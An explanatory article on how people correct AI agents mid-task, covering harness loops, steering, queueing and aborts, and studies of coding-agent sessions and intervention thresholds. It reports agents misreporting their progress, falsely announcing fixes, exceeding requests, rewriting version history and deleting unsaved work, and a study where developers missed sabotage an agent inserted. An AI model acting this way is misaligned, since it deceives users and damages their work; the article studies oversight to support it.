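# Human intervention in a running AI agent: how corrections made during a task are delivered, absorbed and learned from

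## What it means to intervene in a running agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. Software carries out the action, and the model reads the result and chooses again. A run is one execution of a task, from the first request to the final answer. It can take minutes or hours, which gives the person who requested it time to spot a mistake, remember a requirement or change their mind. An intervention is anything that person does during the run to change it.

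Interventions are awkward because they arrive when the work is partly finished. Some of the work is still good, some is now wrong, and the agent may already have sent emails or made payments. Researchers and companies have not agreed on what an agent should do at that point.

### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

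1. The software gathers standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces output.
3. If the output is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model produces a message to the user instead of a tool request, the turn ends and control returns to the user.

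A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The text the model can read at a given step is its context, and every model has a context length limit, so the software also has to manage length. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, the loop checks the context's length after each tool result. If it has passed a threshold, the software condenses the context before calling the model again.

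Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and assigns nearly everything else to the harness, including what the model sees, which tools it may call and when the run may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four requirements: the loop, an interface to tools, management of the context, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes Claude Code as the harness around the Claude model.

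*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that a model has access only to its context, and that the harness determines what enters the context next. A correction typed during a run therefore can't affect the model until the harness inserts it, and then it affects the work only if it changes the model's next actions. It can fail at either step. A stop is different because the harness can block the next tool call whatever the model produces.

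### An invented example

Suppose an agent is arranging a company dinner for an organiser who has given it a date, a budget and a guest list. The agent has booked a block of hotel rooms and a caterer to serve beef as the main course, and has emailed the guests the details, including the menu. It is about to pay the caterer's deposit when the organiser writes, "The menu must be vegetarian."

The hotel rooms are fine, but the caterer has the wrong order and the guests have the wrong menu. The deposit for a meal that nobody should now serve will go through in seconds, and none of this is in the message.

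### Kinds of intervention

Interventions differ in content. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds. An addition supplies details or requirements missing from the first request, a revision corrects a mistake in it, and a retraction removes part of it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme and also tests changes of priority. The remaining kinds of intervention are stops and questions.

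| Content | What the organiser might write | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "We also need a projector." | One more requirement |
| Revision | "It's the 14th, not the 12th." | A new value in place of an old one |
| Retraction | "Forget the hotel, everyone lives nearby." | One requirement fewer |
| Change of priority | "Sort out the caterer first." | The same work in another order |
| Stop | "Stop." | No further action |
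| Question | "How many people have replied?" | An answer, with the work unchanged |

The vegetarian message doesn't fit neatly in the table. If the original request said nothing about food, the message is an addition by Zou and colleagues' definition, and a "restrictive" revision by that of Zhai and colleagues, since it narrows the acceptable dinners. Yet it contradicts a booking and an email. These categories depend on how a message compares with the original request, but the disruption it causes depends on how it compares with the work already done.

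The interruptions in Zou and colleagues' tests never invalidate progress the agent has already made, whereas those in Zhai and colleagues' tests always contradict a commitment it has already carried out. An agent could do well on the first kind of test and still fail to fix the effects of an earlier action that a new instruction contradicts.

"Stop" is also ambiguous. An organiser who types it could mean any of three actions that *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes: a pause, after which the same work may continue; a cancellation, after which nothing takes its place; or a replacement of the work with a new version.

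Interventions also differ in form. A steering message is one that the harness delivers into a run without ending it. An edit changes something the agent is working from, such as its written plan. In a takeover, the person performs steps directly and may then hand control back. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that supports all three. In its example, an employee whose agent is booking a shuttle to work interrupts it and picks a different seat in the agent's browser. *CohortFlow* (2026), a system for selecting groups of patients from clinical data, takes edits further by storing each correction as a local change to the group's definition, so that later steps run from the corrected definition.

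How a user intervenes affects how much the agent must work out for itself. A user who sends a message says what they want, and the agent has to work out what to change. A user who takes over makes one of those changes directly but may not say what they want. If the organiser logs in to the caterer's website and switches the menu herself, the order is right, but the agent may still send a reminder that describes the beef. As a sensible precaution against this, Magentic-UI prompts users who take over the browser to tell the agent about any changes.

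All of these start with the person, whereas approvals start with the agent or its harness. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, asks the user before the agent edits files or runs shell commands. An approval request comes before an action, when the system chooses, and the run waits for the answer. A person intervenes when they have something to say, often after the relevant action. Approvals can make interventions rarer, since an organiser who sees "Confirm beef for all guests?" may remember the vegetarians. But they can't replace interventions, because the designer of an approval step doesn't know in advance what the person will remember later.

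A user's answer to an approval request can also be an intervention. If the user says "Yes, but make it vegetarian", an agent that registers only the "yes" will pay the deposit without making the change. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes among its simulated user behaviours a "late caveat", in which the user mentions a condition just as the agent is about to confirm or execute a finished plan. The agent then has to suspend the pending action, revise the plan and recheck the constraints that the caveat affects.

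### The assumption that the request is complete

Most agents come from a design tradition that makes no provision for intervening during a task. It rests on what Zhai and colleagues call the transactional assumption, under which the user submits a request, the agent works in a closed loop, and the user regains control only when the agent finishes or fails. In the standard designs they review, the agent takes no input from the user after the initial request. A user who notices a problem halfway through can either wait for a result that may be wrong or interrupt the agent and lose its progress.

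Benchmarks for long tasks also largely assume uninterrupted execution, according to Zou and colleagues. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has treated how well agents perform alone on increasingly hard benchmarks as a proxy for practical value. They want agents to show users the points in a task where a choice arises, so that users can direct what happens next instead of accepting or rejecting a finished product. They write that principled ways of doing this are lacking.

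The assumption is also built into the servers that run the models. According to Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, when a user changes an instruction, today's servers abort the old request and submit a new one. In their example, a coding agent is changing a program's API (the interface other programs rely on) when the user asks it to keep the existing API and change only the implementation. Output from the abandoned plan must no longer reach the user, but the model has already processed the code repository, and the new plan needs that processing too. The server has to discard one part of the old work and keep another part, which abort-and-resubmit handles badly.

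Users of some products no longer have to choose between waiting and aborting. Anthropic's Claude Code gives them two ways to redirect a run. Pressing Escape cancels the running tool call and makes the agent wait for instructions. Typing a correction and pressing Enter leaves the agent working, and the model reads the message as soon as the current tool calls finish, within the same turn. So Zhai and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that the assumption is universal among current agents. However, a better input box doesn't settle what should happen to the caterer, the guests and the hotel rooms once a message is delivered.

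### Five conditions of a faithful response

A few researchers have proposed definitions of a good response. Wang and colleagues define steerability, an agent's responsiveness to human control during a task, as a similarity score:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}(\tau', \tau^*)\right]$$

Here τ′ is the agent's trajectory as modified by the intervention (for this measure, the sequence of its actions), τ* is a reference trajectory showing the change the person intended, and the average runs over interventions. This is a reasonable measure, but the hard part is defining τ*, because someone must already know what the right response looks like. *SteerSearch* (2026), which concerns agents that answer questions by searching, asks the model to adopt the newest goal while reusing relevant evidence from earlier phases. That covers search well, but search agents rarely have to follow up with other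 people about earlier actions, such as by calling back a caterer.

None of these has become the agreed standard. As a working standard, we call a response faithful if the agent acts on the intervention promptly, interprets its scope as intended, reconciles it with past work, leaves unaffected work intact, and follows it until the person withdraws it.

An agent should respond to a correction promptly. If the organiser asks for a change to the menu and the agent pays the deposit before dealing with it, the organiser has a right to be annoyed. The response need not be instant, because a harness usually has to wait for a safe point between steps, when it can insert a message without breaking an unfinished action. Even after a direct abort, some obsolete output can still arrive. When Zhang and colleagues aborted requests in vLLM, a widely used model server, the receiving software still got a total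 of 170 obsolete tokens (small chunks of text) across 18 trials.

Scope is harder to determine because the message rarely specifies it. "The menu must be vegetarian" presumably covers every course for every guest, so an agent that adds a vegetarian option beside the beef has read it too narrowly. Changing the hotel breakfast order is probably too wide a reading, but the organiser might want that, and the agent can find out with a short question.

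To reconcile the message with past work, the agent must change the caterer's order and tell the guests. It can't unsend the email, but it can send a correction. How much an agent can repair depends on whether its earlier actions were reversible. Zhai and colleagues report a similar run, in which the user replaced an indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue. A version of the agent that only added the new instruction to the old request continued under the new plan but left its earlier proposal in place, and an automated judge gave it 1 out of 5.

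Leaving unaffected work intact means keeping the hotel rooms when the dinner changes to vegetarian. If the agent cancelled everything and started again, it would arrange the new dinner but might not be able to rebook the rooms. In the barbecue run, the version that restarted from scratch discarded nine completed steps and ran out of its step budget before finishing.

The last condition is that the agent follows the correction for the rest of the run, unless a later message changes it. Suppose the caterer drops out two hours later and the agent has to find another. The new menu must be vegetarian too, even if a hundred tool results have come in since the organiser's message. Anthropic warns in its glossary for Claude Code that instructions given only in conversation may be lost during compaction, the summarising step that frees space in the context. If the organiser later writes that fish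 is fine, the agent should drop the old restriction.

The conditions don't apply equally in every case. After a stop, the agent can't reconcile past work by sending corrections, because a correction is another action. At most, it should report what it has done and what remains unfinished.

### Why obeying the latest message can fail

A much simpler standard is to do what the latest message says. Precedence rules lend it some support. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, says that among instructions of equal authority, explicit ones override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones. That order settles a conflict between a request for beef and a request for vegetarian food, but the date, budget and guest list still apply because nobody has contradicted them.

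An agent that took the organiser's sentence literally could edit the menu document and truthfully report that the menu is now vegetarian, while the caterer still prepares beef. It could also treat the sentence as a new request and draft a vegetarian menu that isn't for any particular event.

Sometimes the latest message has no new content. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes a user who asked for an update to a README file, a project's introductory document. When the agent began running installation commands instead, the user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word. The only new information was the interruption itself, which signaled that the agent was doing the wrong thing. In spoken conversation, an interruption can also mean that the agent should change nothing. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice agents recover from interruptions,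 includes fillers such as "mm-hm", after which the agent should continue its sentence exactly where it broke off.

Formal treatments have the same difficulty. Zhai and colleagues write the updated request as the old one plus the revision, S₀ ∪ {φ}. This works for an addition. For a substitution, the union contains both the old clause and the new one, so the agent still has to determine which earlier instruction no longer applies, and then which of its actions depended on it.

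Interpretation is also risky, because an agent allowed to look past the words can end up favouring a reading that suits the plan it already had. The case for taking words literally is strongest when the instruction is to stop. An agent that reads "stop" as "stop once the deposit has gone through" has interpreted far too much.

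## When people step in, and when it helps

The organiser in the dinner example wrote her message seconds before the deposit went through. Most real corrections come later, after the agent has finished a stretch of work and shown the result. The evidence comes mainly from programmers, because coding agents keep detailed logs and some developers publish theirs.

### Most corrections wait for the end of the turn

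The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, with a prompt that corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Pushing back after a turn was therefore about ten times as common as interrupting one. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

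Short turns explain much of this. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within 90 seconds. Interrupting such a turn halfway through gains the user very little, and most users won't spot a mistake that quickly. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an average adult reads about five.

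Many mistakes also stay hidden until there is something to test. In one session the agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing, which they could hardly have sent earlier. Work on user interfaces, where a person has to look at the screen to judge the result, had one of the highest pushback rates of any topic, at 74%.

The 4.5% figure is a poor guide to long runs because it averages over turns that are mostly too short to interrupt. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 55 minutes, which gives users plenty of time to reconsider. The figure may also miss some corrections made during a turn. *SWE-chat* classifies every prompt other than a hard interruption as pushback or not, so a message typed while Claude Code kept working could be counted as pushback.

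When users interrupted, they often did so as the agent moved from planning to doing. The tool call that ends Claude Code's planning mode made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This is a good moment to object because the user has just seen the plan and the agent hasn't started to carry it out, so there is little or nothing to repair.

All these figures come from developers who chose to log their sessions in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. If a user abandons an agent's output entirely, the session never reaches the dataset, so the dataset probably lacks some of the runs that people were most eager to stop.

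### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions to find out what had gone wrong when users objected. More than a quarter of the sessions come from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies aren't independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted episodes of misalignment, which the researchers defined as breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded nearly half the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Human annotators checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

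The most common problem, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated. For example, one agent was asked for a minimal database change to let a single column accept empty values, and it produced a full migration workflow. Agents misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of episodes, misreported their own progress in 22.58% and wrote faulty code in 17.82%. An episode can fall into more than one category.

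So much of what users write in a correction repeats what they have already told the agent. The repetition adds emphasis but no information, as when the user in the previous section retyped his README request. Changes of mind are less common. *SWE-chat* classifies whole sessions by the user's behaviour, and the most frequent type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the details. Users changed the goal partway through in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote practically all of the committed code, and in 8.0% of the rest. Benchmarks that simulate a user changing the request therefore cover only part of what people do when they step in.

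Most episodes (90.50%) only took extra effort and reduced trust. In another 8.44%, the agent harmed the project in a way that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent that rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. Five of those 11 affected something outside the project.

The conversation showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. An episode was counted only if a user objected, so these figures leave out any mistake that an agent noticed and fixed before the user complained. This definition inflates the 91.49% and almost guarantees that it will be high. The 2.99% is therefore not evidence that agents almost never repair their own mistakes.

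Users report failures more readily than they confirm successes, so a fix that works often goes unmentioned in the conversation. Some of the problems outside the 9.33% may therefore have been solved too.

Correction rates varied with the kind of error. Agents corrected about 20% of malformed commands themselves, presumably because the computer returned an error message at once. Developers were most likely to take over when the agent had done more than they asked, which they did in 13.33% of those cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking undo is easier than describing which changes to remove.

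Supervision also seems to differ between settings. Constraint violations made up 49.49% of episodes when developers worked with agents on the command line and 32.26% when they worked in a code editor. Damage also reached beyond the code more often on the command line. Developers tend to delegate broader jobs there, with more constraints to state and less reason to watch each edit. But the agents and tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show that looser supervision caused the difference.

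Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them. Agents improved faster at writing code than at following instructions.

### Who steps in, and how often

Coding logs contain less information about the people who make the corrections. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recruited 20 people and had each do 20 web tasks with an agent. The researchers set ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and the participants chose the other ten. The agent ran in CowPilot, a framework that lets a person pause the agent and act in its place. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, holds 400 trajectories and records who took each step. On the tasks the researchers set, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps per run and the person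 took 1.6.

Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, to free an agent that was repeating itself, and to take over tasks it was bad at, such as captchas and dropdown menus. They also stepped in to enforce preferences, some of which they hadn't stated until they saw the agent go against them. For example, someone who asks an agent to buy toothpaste may think of the brand only when the agent is about to add the wrong one to the basket.

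For each participant, Huq and colleagues calculated how often the person intervened, how many steps they took relative to the agent, how late in the run they took them, and how often they handed control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups.

| Style | How often they step in | When | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | Keep control, often finishing the task themselves |
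| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Alternate with the agent |
| Hands-off | Almost never | No typical point | Leave the agent to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Hand control back |

The researchers told the algorithm to find four groups among only 20 people, so each group is small. The groups are better read as descriptions of ways to work than as four types of person. They do expose a difficulty for designers, though, because for most of a run a Takeover user who may be about to take the task away from the agent looks exactly the same as a contented Hands-off user.

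Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict interventions. At each step, the model received the history of the run, the current web page and the action the agent was about to take, and output one of two tokens, meaning "ask the user" or "continue". They trained the models on 1,247 steps, each labelled with whether the person had intervened, and tested them on another 251. They left out the Hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict.

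Training raised the share of steps classified correctly from 23.9% to 85.3% for Gemma 27B and from 18.3% to 81.7% for the smaller LLaVA 8B, which are the paper's headline gains of 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points. But a rule that never predicts an intervention also scores 85.3%, because people intervened at only about one test step in seven.

A fairer measure is the F1 score for interventions, which combines the share of predicted interventions that were real with the share of real interventions that the model predicted. Gemma's F1 rose from 0.264 to 0.302, while a rule that predicts an intervention at every step gets 0.257. So Gemma learned mostly that interventions are rare, and a little about when they happen.

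In a follow-up, the researchers built a version of the agent that paused for the user only when the model expected an intervention. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original. However, 12 of the 16 people who tried the new version had never used the old one, and the researchers didn't assign participants to versions at random. This kind of training would be limited even with far more data, because the model learns when people did step in, which isn't the same as when they should have.

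People's habits change with practice too. The Decoder reports on Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code users, in which new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of work steps and experienced users in around 9%. Yet experienced users also let the agent act without any manual approval more often. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%.

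Anthropic interprets these as two ways of supervising. A new user approves each action and can refuse a bad one before it happens, so there is rarely anything to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. If that is right, the interruption rate alone doesn't measure how closely someone is supervising, since a person who checks every action may never interrupt.

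This explanation may be incomplete. Claude Code asks for approval by default, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Part of the shift could be people changing the settings once they know the product. Those who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start.

### The threshold for a useful intervention

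An intervention can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also spoil one that was going well, for instance by making the agent doubt a correct answer. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) work out when the rescues outweigh the losses.

Imagine that an agent attempts the same set of tasks twice, once alone and once with interventions. Let p be the fraction of tasks that fail when the agent works alone. Let r, the recovery rate, be the fraction of those failures that intervening turns into successes, and let d, the disruption rate, be the fraction of the original successes that it turns into failures. Intervening then gains pr and loses (1 − p)d, so the change in the success rate is

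$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d$$

This is positive when pr + pd > d, which gives the condition

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Suppose intervening rescues 20% of the tasks that would have failed (r = 0.2) and ruins 30% of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.3). The threshold for intervening is then 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. If 40 of 100 tasks would fail, intervening in all of them rescues 8 and ruins 18. If 70 would fail, it rescues 14 and ruins 9. At these rates, someone who steps in at the first sign of trouble will do more harm than good unless the agent already had more than a 60% chance of failing.

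The formula gives every task equal weight, but real users don't. If a rescue does w times as much good as a disruption does harm, the threshold becomes d/(wr + d). With w = 3, the threshold in the example drops from 0.6 to one third. An organiser worried about a non-refundable deposit should step in on weaker evidence than one worried about the wording of an invitation.

To test the condition, Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that monitored an agent's work and predicted whether the agent would fail. When the predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that failure was likely. The system could intervene at most three times per task.

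Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of four variants (undoing or warning, each with and without a correction for overconfidence). HotPotQA consists of questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA of general assistant tasks that use the web and other tools, and ALFWorld of simulated household chores.

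| Tasks | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Intervening helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without it, and even there the gains were small. The researchers mainly emphasize Qwen's 2.8-point gain, which they call directional evidence. A high failure rate wasn't enough for intervention to help, since Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and intervening still made it worse. The same critic severely hurt MiniMax's performance but barely affected GLM's, so how an agent responds to a correction evidently matters more than how well the critic predicts failure.

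Nearly all of the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, on tasks the agent would have solved immediately. In a typical case, the agent has the right answer and the critic undoes it. The agent then abandons the answer and starts an unnecessary search, which triggers the critic again. Replacing the standard warning with one written for the specific situation didn't reliably help. It raised Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% Qwen achieved alone, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. Even an ideal critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have added just 4 to 8 points.

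Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of about 50 tasks to estimate p, r and d before switching on such a critic. In their own pilot, with Qwen on ALFWorld, they estimated p at about 0.89, r at 0.12 and d at 0.56. Because p was above the resulting threshold of 0.82, they predicted that intervening would help, and the full test confirmed this. The result is encouraging, but the estimate of d rests on very few cases, because at a success rate of 10.7% only about five of the 50 tasks succeed in a given run.

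Chance also inflates the estimates of r and d. An agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next without any intervention, and this method counts that as a recovery. It counts the reverse as a disruption. These chance differences should roughly cancel out in the overall change.

A bigger caveat is that no person intervened in any of these experiments. The critic could only predict that a run would fail, whereas a person often knows something that the agent doesn't. When the organiser asks for a vegetarian menu, a run that carries on with beef is certain to fail by her new standard. So p is 1, there are no successful runs to disrupt, and stepping in is worthwhile if it has any chance of working. The same is true when a user reads a plan and sees that it breaks a rule. The harm done by the critic's early interventions is therefore not a reason for someone who has read the plan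 to avoid objecting early.

The threshold matters more when the person, too, is acting on a hunch. Suppose a developer sees an agent open an unexpected file and wonders whether it has lost track of the task. The agent may have a good reason, and "That's the wrong file" could make it abandon a correct approach. These experiments don't give values of r and d for human messages, and the three models differed so much that a figure for one agent wouldn't carry over to another. The developer can at least ask the agent what it is doing before redirecting it.

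### How much one person can watch

A person has to pay attention to a run to judge whether it is likely to fail, and developers increasingly divide their attention between several agents. Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research interviewed 14 developers who regularly do this, most commonly with three agents at a time. They generally started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, so they used time they might have spent watching one run to launch another. One developer, who runs five or six at once, described himself as "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

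People often miss problems even when overseeing a single agent. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When the screen showed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

Their remedy is ParallelPilot, a tool used alongside a developer's existing coding agents. It has a planner that shows which tasks depend on each other, a log of what each agent has done, and a dashboard that shows which agents are waiting for input. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried it in a controlled comparison. Each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks (tickets) with the tool, and 20 minutes to complete six similar ones without it.

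The 16 developers completed 0.445 tickets per minute with ParallelPilot and 0.272 without it, an increase of 63%. The number of tickets finished rose by less, from an average of 4.19 to 5.69 out of six, partly because 14 developers ran out of tickets when they had the tool. The peak number of agents running at once averaged 3.25 with the tool and 2.31 without it. The developers also reported spending less effort keeping track, and 14 of the 16 preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup.

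But the developers didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. A study of 16 people can easily miss a modest effect, and these ratings measured how the developers felt, not whether the agents changed course. The tasks also didn't require anyone to review or merge code, which is when a developer normally finds many of the mistakes worth correcting.

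Still, the result makes sense, because a dashboard can show that an agent has stalled or has a question, but not whether its approach is sound or what to say if it isn't. To judge that, someone has to look at the work. Before the experiment, 15 of the 16 participants said they had trouble reconstructing why their agents had made certain decisions, and ten were unsure when to intervene. Long and colleagues suggest that future tools combine the overview with a quick route back to the underlying code and logs, so that a developer who notices a problem can also work out what to tell the agent.

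## How a message reaches an agent that is already working

When a user intervenes during a run, the harness can steer, queue or abort. Steering adds the user's message to the context before the next model call. Queueing holds the message until the current work ends. Aborting cancels the work in progress and doesn't require a message.

GitHub's documentation for the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building applications around its coding agent, recommends steering for corrections and queueing for extra tasks. By that rule, the organiser should send "The menu must be vegetarian" as a steering message. She can queue "When that's done, draft a seating plan", because the agent's current work doesn't depend on it. If the company calls off the dinner, she should abort the task.

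Steering keeps the progress made so far, but it can confuse the agent. GitHub advises users to keep steering messages short and warns that several in quick succession can make the agent's work worse. For a big change of direction, it suggests aborting and starting again.

Products differ in how they handle a message that arrives during a turn. The table covers Claude Code, two GitHub products, Codex CLI (as described in OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*), and the coding agents Kiro and Replit.

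| Product | A message sent during a turn | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Enter steers | Escape cancels the running tool call |
| Codex CLI | Enter steers | Tab queues |
| Copilot CLI | Always steers | No separate queue |
| Copilot SDK | Queues by default | The developer can set a message to steer |
| Kiro | Steers or queues, depending on the mode | A key press drops the current work and starts on the waiting message |
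| Replit | Can wait in a queue | "Steer now" moves it into the current turn |

GitHub's Copilot CLI treats anything typed during a task as steering by default, but an application built on GitHub's SDK queues messages unless its developer chooses otherwise. If the organiser used an application that kept this default, the agent would pay the caterer's deposit before reading that the menu must be vegetarian.

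GitHub prefers queueing as a default because it is predictable and doesn't disrupt work in progress. That's reasonable for an agent that edits files, because the user can easily reverse its changes. Steering is the safer default for an agent that makes payments, since a correction that it reads too late may cost money, while a follow-up task that it reads too early may distract it.

### Checking for messages at safe points

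Steering messages wait for a safe point because of the way tool calls work. When a model requests a tool, the interfaces that serve models generally expect the tool's result to come next, and a user message wedged between the two would leave the request unanswered. The natural place is after all the results are in and before the next model call. A simple loop looks like this:

```
run_turn(first_message):
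    context.add(user_message(first_message))
    repeat:
        # safe point: no tool call is unfinished
        for m in steering.take_all():
            context.add(user_message(m))

        reply = call_model(context)
        context.add(reply)
        if reply requests no tools:
            return                      # the turn ends

        for request in reply.tool_requests:
            context.add(run_tool(request))

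repeat:
    # leftover steering messages go ahead of queued ones
    run_turn(next_message(steering, queue))
```

*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes this approach in an open-source assistant for coding and general tasks. The assistant adds the new message to the conversation as a user message before the next model step, while the tool call in progress continues.

The last line of the pseudocode covers a message that arrives while the model is writing its final answer. That turn has no more safe points, so the message has to start a new turn. In the Copilot SDK, it moves to the front of the queue. Steering then looks exactly like queueing to the user. This may explain why *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reports that a steering message sent while the Codex app was responding took effect only after the turn had finished.

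A message can also arrive before an action starts and still be too late to change it. If the organiser's message arrives while the model is writing a request to pay the deposit, no money has moved yet, but the loop runs the payment before it checks for messages. GitHub documents the same behaviour. Once the agent has committed to a tool call, steering takes effect after that call completes.

A second check, just before each tool call, would close most of the gap:

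```
if steering is not empty and request is hard to undo:
    context.add(result(request, "not run: the user has sent a new message"))
else:
    context.add(run_tool(request))
```

The model would then read the message before deciding whether to request the payment again. If the message was irrelevant, the check would use one extra model call. The harness would also need a list of tools whose actions are hard to undo, but a developer can usually write that in advance.

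### When a tool call takes four minutes

Checks for new messages don't help once a long tool call has started, because a steering message has to wait until the call ends. Suppose an agent runs a script that emails 240 guests, one per second, and the organiser notices after 30 seconds that the menu is wrong. If she sends a steering message, the agent won't read it for another three and a half minutes, and by then the other 210 guests will have received the wrong menu. If she aborts instead and the script stops at once, only the first 30 guests will need a correction.

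Long steps delay messages more than their number suggests. If a message arrives at a random moment, and L is the length of a step, the average wait is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wait}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[L^2]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[L]}$$

Suppose a run has nine steps of ten seconds and one of four minutes. Most messages arrive during the long step, because it takes up 240 of the 330 seconds. The average wait is therefore about 89 seconds, compared with about 17 seconds if every step lasted the average 33 seconds.

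Developers can shorten the wait by splitting long actions into smaller ones. If the script sent ten emails per call, the harness would reach a safe point every ten seconds. Developers can also show the user how many messages are waiting, as GitHub recommends. An organiser who sees that the agent hasn't read her correction may decide to abort instead of waiting.

### What an abort leaves behind

Aborting avoids the wait but leaves work unfinished. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's open-source framework for building agents handles that unfinished work.

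When an interruption signal arrives, AgentScope cancels the agent's loop using asyncio, Python's system for running tasks that spend much of their time waiting. It can keep the model's partial response in the agent's memory, with a note that the user interrupted it. If a tool was sending back results as it worked, AgentScope keeps the results received so far and adds a notice such as "tool execution was interrupted". Developers can customise how the agent reacts through a function called `handle_interrupt`, which might return a fixed reply or call the model for a response that fits the situation.

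Partial results may save the agent from repeating work. The notice that they are incomplete is just as important. If the user interrupts a search for caterers after 12 of 40 results have come back, a model without the notice could mistake the 12 for a complete list and tell the user that no caterer nearby serves vegetarian food.

An unfinished tool request needs more caution than unfinished prose, which does no harm in the context. A payment request that was cut off, for example, may lack the amount or the recipient. The harness should never run an unfinished request, and if it keeps the fragment, it should mark it as not run.

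Even a careful record may not show what happened outside the agent. If the user aborts after the payment request has reached the bank but before the confirmation comes back, the record shows an interrupted call, though the caterer may already have the money. Before trying again, the agent should check whether the payment went through. A later section discusses undoing a completed payment.

Cancellation also depends on how the developer wrote the tool. In asyncio, it takes effect when the task is waiting for something, such as a reply from a server. A tool in the middle of a long calculation can't be cancelled until it next waits. Code that runs in separate threads usually has to check a flag and stop itself. KISS Sorcar's tool for running shell commands responds to such a flag, so the user can cancel a command partway through.

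### Pauses that the software requests

Frameworks also let developers build in pauses for approval, like those in Claude Code's manual mode. LlamaIndex's *Human in the loop* shows how to do this inside a tool. The tool emits an event with the question "Are you sure you want to proceed?" and waits for a second event containing the answer. If the answer may take a while, LlamaIndex suggests saving the run's state to a file or database and resuming later.

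Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* puts the pause in the harness instead, which stops before every tool call unless the developer has exempted the tool. LangGraph, another agent framework, pauses around the tool calls the developer selects. According to Sen, the person can then approve, edit, reject or respond to the action.

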